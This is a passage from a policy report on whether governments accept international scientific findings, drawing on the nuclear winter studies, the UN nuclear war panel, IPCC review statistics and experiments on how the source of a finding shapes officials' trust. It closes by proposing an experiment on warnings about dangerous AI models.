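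The study had an unusual sponsor, the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains American warheads. The National Academies disclose this in the front matter. Alan Robock, a climatologist who has worked on nuclear winter since the 1980s, told Diaz-Maurin before publication that he feared the study would help people discredit decades of research. He had heard members of the nuclear establishment tell the committee that others had exaggerated the environmental effects. One witness, Christopher Yeaw of a research institute sponsored by US Strategic Command, gave as his reason that Russia and China must not come to think environmental concerns would stop America from using its weapons. His statement is rare direct evidence of a motive to play down a risk finding regardless of the data.

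This doesn't mean that the committee was biased. Scientists had disagreed about soot well before it met, and Ross (2025), in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, describes them as still divided. The sponsorship and terms of reference are more relevant to what the study left out. Congress asked only about atmospheric effects other than fallout, so the National Academies did not assess fallout. They recommended that American agencies support projects to compare models, so that researchers can see where and why their results differ.

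#### The UN panel

In December 2024 the UN General Assembly commissioned a broader study from a new Independent Scientific Panel on the Effects of Nuclear War. *Nuclear war effects and scientific research* (resolution 79/238, 2024) provides for 21 experts who serve in a personal capacity. The Secretary-General chose them through a public call and government nominations, considering expertise, impartiality, and a balance of regions and sexes. They must consult widely, including with affected communities, and work "free from political influence". Governments will consider their report at the General Assembly in 2027, but the resolution contains no procedure for them to approve its wording.

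| | First Committee, November 2024 | General Assembly, December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Result (for, against, abstaining) | 144, 3, 30 | 136, 3, 29 |
| China | For | For |
| France, Russia, United Kingdom | Against | Against |
| India, Israel, North Korea, Pakistan | Abstained | Abstained |
| United States | Abstained | Did not vote |

Britain opposed the panel but did not dispute the danger of nuclear war. In *The devastating consequences of a nuclear war are already clear*, his explanation of Britain's vote, ambassador David Riley said the world had long known the facts, a panel could not produce new evidence, and its objectives were vague. He also hoped that voluntary contributions would cover the costs. France and Russia gave no official explanation at the time, according to Diaz-Maurin. Acheson (2024), in *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 22, No. 5*, a disarmament campaign's newsletter,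 reports that Britain and France tried to persuade NATO allies to vote against the panel too. Several, including Germany and Italy, voted for it.

The British argument is weaker than it looks because the American study shows that the effects of a nuclear war on countries outside the fighting remain very uncertain, even though everybody agrees that such a war would be devastating. A government in Africa or Latin America would most want to know about those effects. Rethinking Security (2024) quotes the sponsors making a similar point, that existing studies covered separate aspects of nuclear war and no up-to-date report tied them together for all states and their publics. Acheson claims that the opponents know how destructive their weapons are and want to keep this from the public. That may be part of why they object, but governments that rely on deterrence also have reason to expect that campaigners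 will use any such report against them, whatever its findings.

China's vote is also weak evidence of what its government believes. Tong Zhao, an expert on Chinese nuclear policy, told Diaz-Maurin that Beijing had managed to present itself as more responsible than the other nuclear powers, which could ease some of the pressure on it to explain its growing arsenal.

The panel's membership is more varied than the votes on creating it would suggest. The United Nations' *Secretary-General Announces Members of Independent Scientific Panel on Effects of Nuclear War* lists a scientist from Los Alamos and one from the China Academy of Engineering Physics, which designs China's nuclear weapons. Stenchikov, the Soviet modeller of 1983, is also a member, so people from both sides of the argument over soot, or at least from their institutions, will have to work on the same text. Other members specialize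 in supply chains, animal feed and radiation medicine. No member comes from a national institution in Russia, France, India, Pakistan, Israel or North Korea. Any of those governments could later say that nobody it trusts took part, although two of them voted against creating the panel.

Some members have public positions on nuclear weapons. Sébastien Philippe, a researcher at Princeton, advises on the treaty that prohibits them. Masao Tomonaga, a doctor who survived the bombing of Nagasaki, told reporters at the first meeting that the panel hoped to influence nuclear states by showing that a nuclear war "would annihilate the human race", according to Jiji Press' *U.N. Nuclear War Panel Launched with Hibakusha as Deputy Chair*. Few people know more than Tomonaga about what radiation does to a population, but he announced the panel's conclusion two years before its report, and a government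 that wants to dismiss the panel as a campaign will quote him.

The panel first met in September 2025 and elected Ana María Cetto, a Mexican physicist, as chair. That October she told governments that it had divided its work among three groups, on the physics of nuclear explosions, direct harm to people and ecosystems, and economic and social effects (Cetto (2025), *Briefing by Prof. Ana María Cetto*, which includes the timetable). At a consultation the panel held in New York on 30 April 2026, civil society groups asked for transparency and regular contact (Human Rights Now (2026), *Report on the Side Event at the 2026 NPT Review Conference II*). *Independent Scientific Panel on the Effects of Nuclear War* (2026), a conference listing from UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, gives 14 September as the scheduled date of a session in Geneva. The panel had published no findings by early October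 2026. Current research suggests it may have severe effects to report. Pugwash's *Stockholm workshop on Effects of a Nuclear War* (2026), a report by an organisation of scientists who work on disarmament, says that in some scenarios with a lot of soot, the world would cool by more than it did in the last ice age.

### Neutrality, openness and participation in the four disputes

| Dispute | Neutrality | Openness | Participation |
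|---|---|---|---|
| Fallout | Low at the AEC; opposed interests balanced on UNSCEAR | Bomb designs secret, but any country could measure fallout at home | Both blocs and countries that wanted tests to end |
| Test detection | Low, since both superpowers had a stake | One side's data in 1959; direct measurement by both in 1988 | Both blocs throughout |
| Yellow rain | Low; the accuser gathered the evidence | Few samples, doubtful handling, secret intelligence | None by the accused, who kept UN investigators out |
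| Nuclear winter | Mixed; campaigners and weapons agencies both involved | Published models, but few observations to test them against | Both blocs from 1983; 21 experts from many regions on the UN panel |

The neutrality of the experts explains surprisingly little about whether governments accepted findings in these cases. The Joint Verification Experiment had no neutral party, yet it produced some of the firmest agreement because each government could trust its own cable and seismometers. That fits the theory that a source's motives matter less when the listener can verify the evidence. The yellow rain case also fits, although the governments involved were friendly. Those that received samples ran their own tests, and their laboratories failed to support their ally's claim.

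Governments could be open without giving up their secrets. The crushed-cable method revealed a bomb's yield but very little about its design, and Japanese chemists needed only the ash for their analysis. In the yellow rain affair, however, the secrecy covered the witnesses, the handling of samples and the intelligence, which a sceptic needed to see.

The value of participation depended on what the participants contributed. Soviet scientists took part in 1958 and accepted a joint report, but a few months later they had no data of their own to judge the American revision. In nuclear winter research, they supplied a model but borrowed most of its inputs. By 1988, they had decades of seismic records and a nuclear explosion for the Americans to measure.

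Governments' interests limit what can be concluded from these cases. Soviet negotiators refused new seismic data in 1959, when accepting it would have meant more inspectors, and Gorbachev's government invited American seismologists to Kazakhstan when it wanted a test ban and better relations. Both the instruments and the political climate had improved by then, so their effects can't be separated. Nuclear winter is the clearest case of a finding that governments could believe without acting on it. No nuclear state has denied that a large nuclear war would be a catastrophe, but none has given up its weapons because of the predicted climate effects, since governments that rely on deterrence think disarming alone would also be dangerous.

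## Statistical studies of who writes and edits international assessments

In several of the environmental and weapons disputes, governments came to accept a finding after their own scientists had joined the research, but too much else changed at the same time to tell whether joining made the difference. This is easier to measure at the IPCC, which keeps a written record of the changes governments asked its authors to make. Researchers can compare how dozens of governments reacted to the same paragraph and check which requests succeeded.

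### How the IPCC writes a report

The IPCC works in cycles of five to seven years. Its three working groups cover the physical science of climate change, its effects and the ways to limit it. Each group's report usually exceeds 1,000 pages, so its short Summary for Policymakers matters most in politics.

Governments first agree on the outline of each IPCC report. An office in each country, usually in a ministry, and some outside organisations then nominate experts. The IPCC's Bureau, a committee that member governments elect, chooses among the nominees. The chosen experts write the chapters and a draft summary, and label their claims with standard terms such as "high confidence". O'Reilly describes this highly specialised language in *Uncertainty*. Governments send written comments on the draft summary, and the IPCC's authors decide which to accept. Finally, delegates meet the authors for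 a week or more and go through the revised summary line by line.

Approval requires consensus, so a single delegation can hold up a sentence. The report's authors can refuse wording that contradicts the underlying chapters, but this protects the summary better against false statements than against omissions. *Government Influence in Information Production in International Organizations* (Bayer and Crippa, 2025) mentions that governments once kept climate reports from grouping countries by wealth and past emissions. Those governments probably feared that negotiators would use the groups to decide who should pay.

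### What governments try to change

Bayer and Crippa studied the 4,954 comments that governments sent on the 43-page draft of the 2022 summary on limiting climate change. They divided the draft into 40 passages and counted each government's comments on each passage. They then tested whether governments of countries with more oil wealth per inhabitant commented more.

For each passage, the model predicts about 3 comments from a country with almost no oil (such as Spain), 9 from Norway and 13 from Saudi Arabia. The estimate for Saudi Arabia is very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 6 to 29. The link between oil and comments held when Bayer and Crippa controlled for emissions, the size of the economy, scientific output, the size of the delegation and whether English was an official language.

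France and Germany were also among the most active governments, although neither has much oil. Bayer and Crippa suggest that having large oil companies gives a country a similar interest, and they attribute the many comments from small island states to the threat warming poses to their survival. If oil wealth, oil companies and vulnerability to warming all count as interests, almost any ranking of governments would fit the theory.

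Their other test is more convincing because it is based on where in the text each government commented. Countries with large industrial sectors were more likely to comment on passages about capturing carbon dioxide and storing it underground, which factories could use to keep operating. Countries with large farm sectors were more likely to comment on passages about farming and forests. In both cases, a country whose sector was one standard deviation larger than average was about 40 percentage points more likely to comment at least once than a country with an average-sized sector. The same difference in beef consumption made a country about 15 points more likely to comment on passages about farming.

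Bayer and Crippa acknowledge that this still doesn't prove that interests caused the comments. A country with many farms also has many experts on farm emissions, who may simply have spotted mistakes. Only 42 of the IPCC's 195 member governments commented, not counting a joint submission by the European Union. The others may have been satisfied, uninterested or short of staff.

An earlier conference draft, *Government Influence in Information Production of International Organizations* (Bayer and Crippa, 2024), compared successive versions of the same summary. Its similarity score is 1 when two paragraphs are identical and falls towards 0 as more characters have to change to turn one into the other. Compared with the original draft, the average paragraph scored 0.51 in the version revised after written comments and 0.39 in the approved text. Much of the rewriting therefore took place before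 the delegates met.

The score measures changes in spelling, not meaning. Changing "likely" to "unlikely" reverses a finding but scores 0.75, while reordering a paragraph without changing its meaning can score much lower. The score also can't show who prompted a change.

The abstract of the 2024 draft claims that governments interfere most on topics they expect to matter in UN climate negotiations. The paper tests whether countries that earn more from fossil fuels comment more, but it does not measure which topics mattered in the negotiations. In the simplest model, each extra percentage point of GDP from oil was associated with a rise of 1.4 points in the probability of a substantive comment on a given paragraph. The estimate rises to between 6 and 8 points when the model also controls for total income from natural resources. Because that total includes oil income, the two coefficients need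 to be added together, which gives only 2 to 3 points. Income from coal and gas also predicted purely editorial comments, such as grammar corrections, which should be unrelated to national interests.

Hai (2025) provides better evidence on negotiations in *The Global Politics of Scientific Consensus*, finding that governments try to influence the IPCC's account of the science to suit their bargaining positions. Hai used records of the approval meetings for six summaries, covering 574 statements, and placed countries on a scale by which wordings they challenged or defended. Countries' voting records at the UN General Assembly explained 48% of the variation in their positions on this scale, while their total emissions explained only 13%. The main arguments were between large polluters on different sides of world politics, such as the United States and India, and less often between large polluters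 and the countries most at risk. Small delegations speak rarely, however, so their governments may look more moderate than they are.

Hai also found that political opponents disagreed slightly less over statements the IPCC had marked as uncertain, possibly because large polluters can agree to stress the doubts when the science is weak but argue over who gets the blame when it is strong. If so, better evidence may settle whether a danger is real but intensify disputes over which countries the text singles out.

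### Whose comments succeed

Crippa and Bayer (2026), in *The Politics of National Ties in International Organization Reports*, examined how the IPCC's authors responded to 3,646 of the comments on the 2022 summary. Research assistants compared the text before and after the written review and recorded whether the authors had accepted each comment or deleted text because of it. They counted even small changes that addressed a comment. By this measure, the authors accepted 31% of the comments and deleted text in response to 8%.

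Authors can accept a comment without making a report more political. The United States asked why solar panels and onshore wind turbines with about the same total capacity supplied different shares of the world's electricity, and the authors added an explanation. They did not act on a request from Argentina, a large beef exporter, to replace "plant-based diets" with "low carbon options". Crippa and Bayer treat the draft as an approximation of pure science and changes to it as political, so they would count the explanation added for the United States as a step away from science.

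Each passage of the summary cites the chapters behind it, so Crippa and Bayer could identify the team responsible and calculate what share of it worked at universities in the commenting country. The probability that the team accepted a comment rose by about 0.7 percentage points for each extra percentage point in that share. This estimate controls for each country's average success and for how readily the team changed each passage. On one passage about energy demand, British academics made up 12% of the team, which implies an advantage of 8 or 9 points for British comments. The effect on deletions was smaller and statistically weak.

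Crippa and Bayer found no clear advantage for a government's comments when employees of its ministries or companies were on the author team. That counts against the idea that governments give their authors orders, since a civil servant should be easier to instruct than a professor. They argue instead that academics have career reasons to please their own governments, which make prestigious appointments and decide which fields get research money. In their survey of 225 current and former IPCC authors, 26% gave future appointments as a motive for joining, and about two-thirds said the reports influence national research priorities.

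A more innocent explanation is that a country with many leading experts on energy demand probably also has officials who write good comments about it, perhaps with those experts' help. Adjusting for a country's average success doesn't remove this advantage, because the advantage applies only to certain topics.

Crippa and Bayer ran an experiment that could have distinguished between the two explanations. They showed 167 of the surveyed authors made-up draft sentences and government comments, and randomly attributed each comment to the author's home government or a foreign one, so that the comments were of equal quality on average. Authors were about 5 points less likely to accept a comment from their own government, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. Crippa and Bayer say the sample was too small. They also suggest that authors were afraid of looking partisan because they had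 to decide alone, without the full report to justify their choices, but they offered this explanation after seeing the results. The experiment weakens the case for favouritism without ruling it out.

If the explanation is right, publishing the names of the IPCC authors who decided on each comment might discourage favouritism. Authors make these decisions in teams, and governments don't know who accepted what. If the names were published, however, governments would also know whom to put under pressure.

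The selection process makes it difficult for governments to exploit favouritism by placing friendly authors on the chapters they care about. For the sixth round of reports, the Bureau chose 721 authors from 2,858 nominees, so no government could count on getting a particular person chosen. Crippa and Bayer also found that governments did not comment more often on passages their own academics were responsible for, as they might have if they had planned to use those academics.

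Whatever its cause, the advantage favours countries with many academics on the author teams. The 2022 report on limiting climate change drew more than a third of its authors from the United States, Britain, Germany, Japan and India. But the governments of Belgium and Saint Lucia also had high success rates, with few or no authors from their own countries.

### Counting authors

According to the IPCC (2025), the share of authors from developing countries and economies in transition rose from 44% in the sixth assessment round to 51% in the seventh. It has appointed 664 experts for the seventh round. In *IPCC’s seventh assessment has record-high representation from global south*, an analysis for the climate news site Carbon Brief, Tandon (2025) counted authors by where they work and put the global south's share at 42%, the highest for any set of main assessment reports since the first in 1990.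 Counting by citizenship gives 50%.

The gap between 42% and 50% reflects how many scientists work abroad. Of the 59 authors at British institutions, 28 are citizens of other countries, including Kenya and Chile. Saudi institutions employ 13 authors, but only five authors are Saudi citizens. Which count to use depends on how participation is supposed to affect acceptance. If participation works through scientists advising their own ministries, as Haas argued, a Kenyan professor in London may do little to persuade officials in Nairobi, and the lower figure is the better guide.

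Neither count measures influence over content. A country can have several authors on chapters that have little to do with its problems and none on the chapter that matters most to it. Authors also have to work with the research that exists. Adding more Asian authors, for example, could not have supplied the field measurements that corrected the IPCC's estimate of methane from rice fields.

Money also affects how much appointed authors can take part. An author who can't attend the drafting meetings still counts towards the 51%. The IPCC expects governments to pay for their authors' travel if they can, and tries to support authors from poorer countries through a trust fund. At a recent session, the IPCC's chair asked governments for predictable contributions over several years because this money keeps developing countries involved.

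The American case shows that the number of authors from a country is a poor guide to its government's attitude. Tandon found that the United States has 55 authors in the seventh round, second only to Britain. Yet in February 2025 Donald Trump kept the American delegation away from a planning meeting for the reports, and scientists at two federal bodies were told to stop work on them.

None of these studies tests whether governments used the reports differently once more of their own scientists had helped write them. CIPS's *Whose Views?*, an article from a research centre at the University of Ottawa, observes that government reports on climate change almost always begin by citing the IPCC. Citation would therefore be a poor test, since better representation could hardly make it more common. Policy changes would be more informative but harder to attribute to better representation, because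 the evidence for climate change and the visible damage from it both grew over the same decades as the share of authors from poorer countries.

### Whether approval binds governments

Critics of government editing worry that it weakens the text. In December 2023, the United Arab Emirates, which was presiding over the UN climate summit, claimed there was "no science" behind the demand to phase out fossil fuels to keep warming below 1.5°C. It could point to the IPCC's latest report on limiting climate change, which mentioned a phase-out only once, in passing. Fossil fuel producers had successfully lobbied to remove such references while the IPCC's reports were being approved.

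The usual defence is that delegates find it harder to disown a text they have approved. Bayer and Crippa note that the IPCC lets governments take part so that they will share ownership of its reports. In the same volume as O'Reilly's chapter, Kari De Pryck examines how authors and governments reach that shared ownership during line-by-line approval.

Studies have shown that governments try to change the text of international assessments and often succeed, at least in the written review of one summary. They haven't shown that the changes made that summary milder overall. Small island states also comment heavily, and many of them want stronger language. The studies also don't measure whether governments that approved a sentence are less likely to dispute it afterwards.

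Theory gives some reason to think both sides are right. A sentence about the harm from burning oil should be more convincing to readers who know that Saudi Arabia could have held it up and didn't, just as an adviser is more persuasive when he speaks against his known bias. An omission is much harder to interpret, because readers can't tell whether the evidence was weak or a delegation objected. Line-by-line approval may therefore make the remaining sentences more persuasive but exclude some of the most important ones.

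Testing the second half would require comparing how governments treat approved and unapproved findings. Comparing how often delegates at climate talks dispute the summary and the longer chapters behind it would be a biased test. The summary already leaves out the sentences that governments objected to most, so delegates would probably dispute it less even if approval had no binding effect. A fairer test would compare similar findings from bodies with different rules, such as the IPCC and the UN's scientific panel on AI, which chose to avoid government approval. But climate change and AI affect governments' interests so differently that the rules might explain only a small part of any difference in how governments treat the findings.

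## Experiments on whether the source country changes belief

Researchers have tried versions of the comparison proposed at the start, in which everyone reads the same finding but the source named on it is chosen at random. The groups should have the same interests and opinions on average, so a systematic difference between them comes from the named source.

Several of the experiments with officials vary the country where a policy was tested rather than the country the researchers come from. An official who sets aside a Kenyan trial of school meals may fully trust the researchers but doubt that the result is relevant to his own schools. A foreign ministry that suspects a rival's laboratory of exaggerating is judging its honesty, and could do so even if the finding were highly relevant.

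### Brazilian officials and foreign studies

*How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, 2021) reports an experiment with 764 officials from 579 Brazilian municipalities, about half of them mayors, at conferences in 2017 and 2018. The officials estimated how much a programme for young children would improve the children's cognitive skills if their own municipality ran it. They then learned where researchers had tested such a programme and on how many children, and could bid to see the result. The four studies came from Jamaica (130 children), Colombia (1,420), Michigan (123) and the United States as a whole (4,667).

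Officials bid for study results with tickets in a lottery for a trip to the United States. Each had 100 tickets and offered about 45 on average, so they evidently wanted to know the results. They offered 3.8 more tickets for the two large studies, with a standard error of 0.8. They offered only 0.4 more for the studies from the two poorer countries, also with a standard error of 0.8, so the true difference is probably less than two tickets in either direction. They bid on each study before seeing its result, but most bids came in a second round, when most officials had already seen another study's result.

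After reading a result, officials moved their estimate about a third of the way towards it. They gave studies from poorer countries only 0.01 more weight, with a standard error of 0.03. They gave clearly more weight to large studies, though less than the difference in size seemed to justify. About 28% ignored the result and kept their original estimate.

Brazilian officials still saw differences between countries. They expected such programmes to achieve more in rich countries, and expected results in their own municipality to be close to those in poor ones. In a follow-up survey, some preferred the Colombian and Jamaican studies because living standards there were lower, while others preferred the American studies because living standards there were higher. Opposite preferences can cancel out, leaving an average preference near zero.

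The experiment included only one rich country, the United States, and no Brazilian study to compare with the foreign ones. The prize, which included a tour of Harvard, may also have attracted officials who already thought well of America.

In a second experiment, Hjort and colleagues measured policy instead of belief. They randomly chose 881 of 1,818 mayors and invited them to a 45-minute session on research into letters that remind people to pay their taxes. About 38% of them came. Surveyors phoned the municipalities 15 to 24 months later. Attending the session had raised the use of reminder letters by an estimated 10.3 percentage points, from a base of 32% (standard error 5.3 points, 95% confidence interval from about zero to 21).

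The research included a Peruvian trial, so foreign evidence can apparently lead to a change of policy, the highest of the four levels of acceptance. But conditions were very favourable. Reminder letters are cheap, they bring in money, and no other country gains if a Brazilian town sends them. A Brazilian instructor presented the research at a meeting of the mayors' own association, with no foreign researcher present. Every mayor who attended heard the same presenter, so the experiment can't show whether a visiting American would have been less persuasive. Hjort and colleagues also acknowledge that a recommendation without any evidence might have worked just as well.

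### Evidence from home

Vivalt, Coville and KC (2024), in *Local Knowledge, Formal Evidence, and Policy Decisions*, included the comparison missing in Brazil. They surveyed 172 people, mostly at workshops run by the World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank. About half were government officials from low- and middle-income countries, and the rest worked for aid agencies and similar organisations. Each person repeatedly chose between two imaginary programmes to raise school enrolment. The programmes differed in how much they had raised enrolment, where and how researchers had evaluated them, how precise the estimates were, and whether a local expert recommended them.

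Judging by their answers, officials would accept a programme with an estimated effect 6.4 percentage points smaller (standard error 3.1) if the evaluation came from their own country rather than from another region of the world. They would give up 5.4 points (standard error 3.0) for a local expert's recommendation. These are large concessions, since the median effect of 36 cash-transfer programmes on enrolment was 5.1 points. In a later version of the paper, Vivalt and colleagues put the two figures at 5.8 and 5.0.

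The two groups of officials faced different comparisons, which could explain why they seem to disagree about whether location matters. The Brazilians could choose only among foreign studies. When Vivalt and colleagues compared one foreign study with another, their officials also made little distinction, valuing an evaluation from a neighbouring country only 0.7 points more than one from another region (standard error 2.9). Both experiments are therefore consistent with officials treating evidence from home as special and foreign sources as much alike, although the experiment by Vivalt and colleagues is too small to rule out a moderate preference for neighbours.

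The tasks also differed. A mayor may want to know what happened in Michigan out of curiosity, but he needs more confidence that a result applies locally before choosing a programme for his own town. The Brazilians also gave up real lottery tickets, while the workshop participants answered hypothetical questions and lost nothing by favouring their own country.

Officials valued a local expert's advice, which supports the suggestion in the African climate forecasts that foreign bodies should work through local ones. But each programme had either a local expert's recommendation or none, so the result could equally reflect respect for experts in general rather than a preference for local ones. A local expert may also know something that the evaluation missed, such as whether rural schools have enough teachers. In that case officials would be right to listen, and a foreign body that recruited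 the expert only to present its findings would gain less than the full 5.4 points.

American evidence on whether officials care where research was done is mixed. *Evidence-Based Decisions and Education Policymakers* (Nakajima, 2021) found that state and local education officials preferred research from places similar to their own. But *What policymakers want* (Spohn, Lasky-Fink and Linos, 2026) found that location had relatively little influence on 1,713 local government employees. In November 2025, the employees were shown tables comparing two imaginary programmes on housing, crime or staff wellbeing. The tables randomly varied 15 items, including whether the evaluation had taken place in the employee's own city, a neighbouring city, another state or outside the United States. Only 0.7% of the employees emailed responded, so those who did may have been unusually interested in research.

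The same experiment also bears on a problem of cause and effect in the Harvard framework, which is that people may call a source unreliable because they dislike its conclusion. Employees were 28 percentage points more likely to recommend a programme with a large effect than one with none. They also rated evaluations that found a large effect as more trustworthy, by a third of a standard deviation, although the experiment paired methods with results at random. So a study's findings can change people's opinion of how well it was done, and this is presumably true of governments too.

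### The same brief from an ally, an opponent and a foreign university

*How Research Affects Policy* inspired a Spanish experiment that comes closer to the problem of distrust. In *Ideological Alignment and Evidence-Based Policy Adoption*, García-Hombrados, Jansen and colleagues (2024) sent identical advice to officials in thousands of municipalities and varied who appeared to back it. They advised officials to make changes such as adding photographs and details of local festivals to their town's Wikipedia page. Earlier research had found that such additions increased overnight stays by 9%. The changes cost almost nothing and appealed equally to left and right.

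The researchers randomly divided 5,678 municipalities into six groups of about 950. One group received a policy brief from a prominent think tank that shared its local government's politics, another received the same brief from a think tank on the opposite side, and a third received it from a professor at the London School of Economics (LSE). Two more groups received a link to an article in a newspaper that either shared or opposed the local government's politics. The last group received nothing. Coders who didn't know which group a municipality was in then checked seven months of Wikipedia edits.

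| Source of the advice | Change in adoption (percentage points) | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Think tank on the same side | +1.7 | 0.8 |
| Think tank on the opposite side | +0.2 | 0.8 |
| London School of Economics | +1.0 | 0.9 |
| Newspaper on the same side | +1.7 | 0.9 |
| Newspaper on the opposite side | +0.4 | 0.8 |

Without any advice, 2.6% of towns made such changes. Advice from a friendly source raised that share by about two-thirds, while the same words from an opponent had almost no effect. The difference between the two sources was statistically significant (p = 0.02). Officials were no less likely to open the brief when it came from an opponent, so the advice apparently failed after they had seen it.

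The LSE's result was about halfway between the other two, but the experiment was too small to distinguish it from either. Even a clear result wouldn't have shown whether it mattered that the LSE was foreign, academic or outside Spanish party politics. Every group received the email from a Spanish tourism research centre, so even the LSE group got its information through a domestic intermediary.

García-Hombrados and colleagues also surveyed 1,600 local policymakers about a different policy that sounded beneficial but had done harm. They attributed the evidence of harm to a source that shared the policymaker's politics, one with opposing politics or one with no obvious politics. Policymakers changed their minds much less when the source was an opponent. They believed the source with no obvious politics about as readily as the friendly one. If the same is true between countries, a body with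 no visible side could persuade officials as well as an ally could, at least when the ally's side has nothing to gain from the finding.

Spanish officials largely ignored the opposing think tank's advice, even though party rivalry is milder than rivalry between states and they had no reason to believe it would profit if they added a photograph of the church. The advice was free and harmless, but only about 4% of towns acted on it when it came from a friendly source and about 3% when it came from an opponent. Before seeing the results, 84 academics who study policy had predicted about 34% and 21%.

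### Clinicians and reviewers

Medical researchers have tested country labels more directly, by changing only the authors' country on a summary of research. Harris and colleagues (2017) did this with 347 English clinicians in a crossover experiment, which compares each participant's responses under different labels. According to *Weak evidence of country- and institution-related status bias in the peer review*, the clinicians considered research slightly more relevant, and were slightly more willing to recommend it to a colleague, when it appeared to come from a rich country.

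The same team had less clear results with 899 professors at American schools of public health. The professors were more likely to refer a colleague to one of the four summaries when its authors seemed to work in a rich country. The results for the other three were inconclusive, and the country label had no detectable effect on how strong the professors thought the evidence was. With four summaries and several ratings of each, one positive result could easily be due to chance. A later experiment, which covered the social sciences as well as medicine, again found only weak signs of bias by country.

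The status of an author's university may matter more when reviewers make real decisions. A computer science conference assigned 500 papers to reviewers, about half of whom could see the authors' names. Those who could see the names were more likely to accept papers from top-ranked universities. They may have been snobbish, or they may have used reputation as a rough guide to quality, as Cash and colleagues say officials do.

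These experiments tested whether professionals look down on research from poor countries. That bias may affect how American officials read a Kenyan study of AI fraud, but the experiments are an unreliable guide to how they read a Chinese study of dangerous models. Officials can respect a Chinese laboratory's technical ability and still suspect its motives. They could even be more suspicious of a skilled laboratory, since it is better at choosing a test that gives the result it wants.

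### Foreign vaccines and the World Health Organization

Surveys about COVID-19 vaccines also involve national rivalry and a personal stake. In *Factors Associated With US Adults' Likelihood of Accepting COVID-19 Vaccination*, Kreps, Prasad and colleagues (2020) asked 1,971 American adults about hypothetical vaccines that varied in effectiveness, side effects, country of origin and endorsements. According to the summary in *Public Perceptions of COVID-19 Vaccines*, people were less willing to be vaccinated if the vaccine was foreign, especially if it was Chinese. Approval by the American Centers for Disease Control and Prevention or the World Health Organization (WHO) made them more willing.

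*A choice experiment assessment of stated early response to COVID-19 vaccines* (Daziano, 2022) reports a similar pattern in a second survey, of 2,723 Americans. Respondents preferred American and British vaccines to a German one and reacted very negatively to a Chinese one. Familiarity might explain why they preferred the British vaccine to the German one, but hostility can't, since Britain and Germany are both US allies.

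Respondents saw the same effectiveness figures whatever the country, so the label had an effect of its own. They may have doubted the figures, worried about how a Chinese factory would make the vaccine, or disliked the idea of buying from China. Only doubt about the figures concerns the credibility of a finding.

These results also shouldn't be applied directly to warnings, because the claim that a vaccine is safe and effective is a reassurance from a source that wants people to take the vaccine. By the Bayesian reasoning set out earlier, people should discount a reassurance from such a source but take its warnings more seriously than anyone else's. An American who refused a Chinese vaccine might readily believe a Chinese report that the same vaccine caused heart problems. Strong public distrust of Chinese vaccines therefore doesn't show that Americans would dismiss a Chinese finding that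 a Chinese AI model was dangerous.

The WHO result is encouraging for international bodies, especially given its timing. Kreps and colleagues ran their survey on 9 July 2020, days after the Trump administration formally notified the United Nations that the United States would leave the WHO. The WHO's approval still increased willingness on average, although it could have put many people off. The survey measured what citizens think of a medicine, and it doesn't show whether a health ministry would trust the WHO over its own scientists, or whether an endorsement from a single foreign expert would have any effect.

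### Applying the results to governments

None of these experiments used a warning about AI. The American officials in them worked for states, cities and counties, and none set out to compare Chinese or Indian officials with others. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 may fill these gaps, but the research for this report did not include a search for them.

Experiments with individuals could overstate how much a finding's source matters to governments. Participants have a few minutes to read a short summary and can't ask anyone for help, so the named source is one of the few clues they have to whether the finding is true. A government can ask its own laboratory to repeat the test, as Britain did with the yellow rain samples, and the source then matters much less.

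The experiments could also understate the effect, because hardly anyone in them had a reason to mislead. For example, a Brazilian mayor's belief in a study of Jamaican children doesn't reduce a foreign company's sales, and the data aren't kept secret for national security. Among the experiments with officials, the Spanish one had the clearest element of rivalry and also found one of the clearest differences between sources. The cheap-talk model predicts this pattern, but one experiment on Wikipedia pages is weak evidence for a claim about nuclear powers.

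Experiments are least informative about what governments admit in public. Survey answers are usually confidential, so they can reveal what an official privately believes, but not whether a Chinese ministry, for example, would cite an American test that its own experts found convincing.

### An experiment on warnings about AI

A direct test would recruit officials from a country that buys AI models from both the United States and China, such as Indonesia. Each official would read that a new model had broken into the control software of a water utility. Researchers would randomly vary whether the institute that ran the test was American or Chinese, and do the same for the model. The officials would estimate the danger before and after reading. The invented numbers in the table below show how far their estimates might rise.

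| | American model | Chinese model |
|---|---|---|
| American institute | 22 points | 12 points |
| Chinese institute | 6 points | 16 points |

In this example, the American institute's warnings raise the estimate by an average of 17 points and the Chinese institute's by 11. The 6-point difference measures general trust in the two countries' research. Warnings about a country's own model raise the estimate by an average of 19 points and warnings about the other country's model by 9, so suspicion of a rival's motives accounts for 10 points. Researchers who tested only warnings about Chinese models would find a rise of 12 points for the American institute and 16 for the Chinese one, and would wrongly conclude that Indonesian officials trusted Chinese research more.

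The researcher could then vary whether officials can check the result. Half would be told that Indonesia's own cybersecurity agency had the model, the test questions and the computers to repeat the work, and the other half would be told that the questions were secret. If Milgrom's model is right, the 10-point difference should shrink in the first group. The researcher could also test whether the burden of acting on the finding matters by telling some officials that a safe model was available at the same price and telling others that replacing the model would take two years.

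Officials would also have to say whether they would cite the finding in a bulletin, advise their minister to endorse it, or ban the model from utilities. Their answers could differ for each action. For example, they might be willing to act on a Chinese warning but not to endorse it.

Finding enough participants would be difficult. Suppose about half of officials would ban the model. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point difference between two sources, the researcher would need about 390 officials per source. A 5-point difference would require nearly 1,600 per source. Few governments have that many people working on AI. Each official could judge several warnings, but after the second or third they would probably guess what the experiment was about and try to look impartial.

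The labels also ought to be true. A researcher who falsely told officials that a Chinese institute had condemned an American model could cause a diplomatic incident if an official reported the claim to a minister. It would be safer to use a result that institutes in both countries had obtained, and to name only one of the institutes to each official. The Spanish researchers did something similar when they persuaded think tanks on opposite sides to support the same brief.

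A more ambitious version would test organisations instead of individuals. A national cybersecurity agency could send several thousand water utilities the same genuine warning, name to each utility, at random, one of the two institutes that had confirmed it, and check six months later which utilities had removed the model. The low response in Spain suggests that the researchers would need a great many utilities, although managers may take a threat to their pumps more seriously than a missing photograph. The experiment would show whether people responsible for a danger act on a rival's warning, but not whether their government would admit that the rival was right, because utilities don't negotiate with foreign powers.

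## International assessments of AI risk and how governments received them

Governments have responded publicly to two international assessments of AI risk. Britain started the International AI Safety Report in 2023, and the United Nations set up the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in 2025. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, chairs the report and co-chairs the panel.

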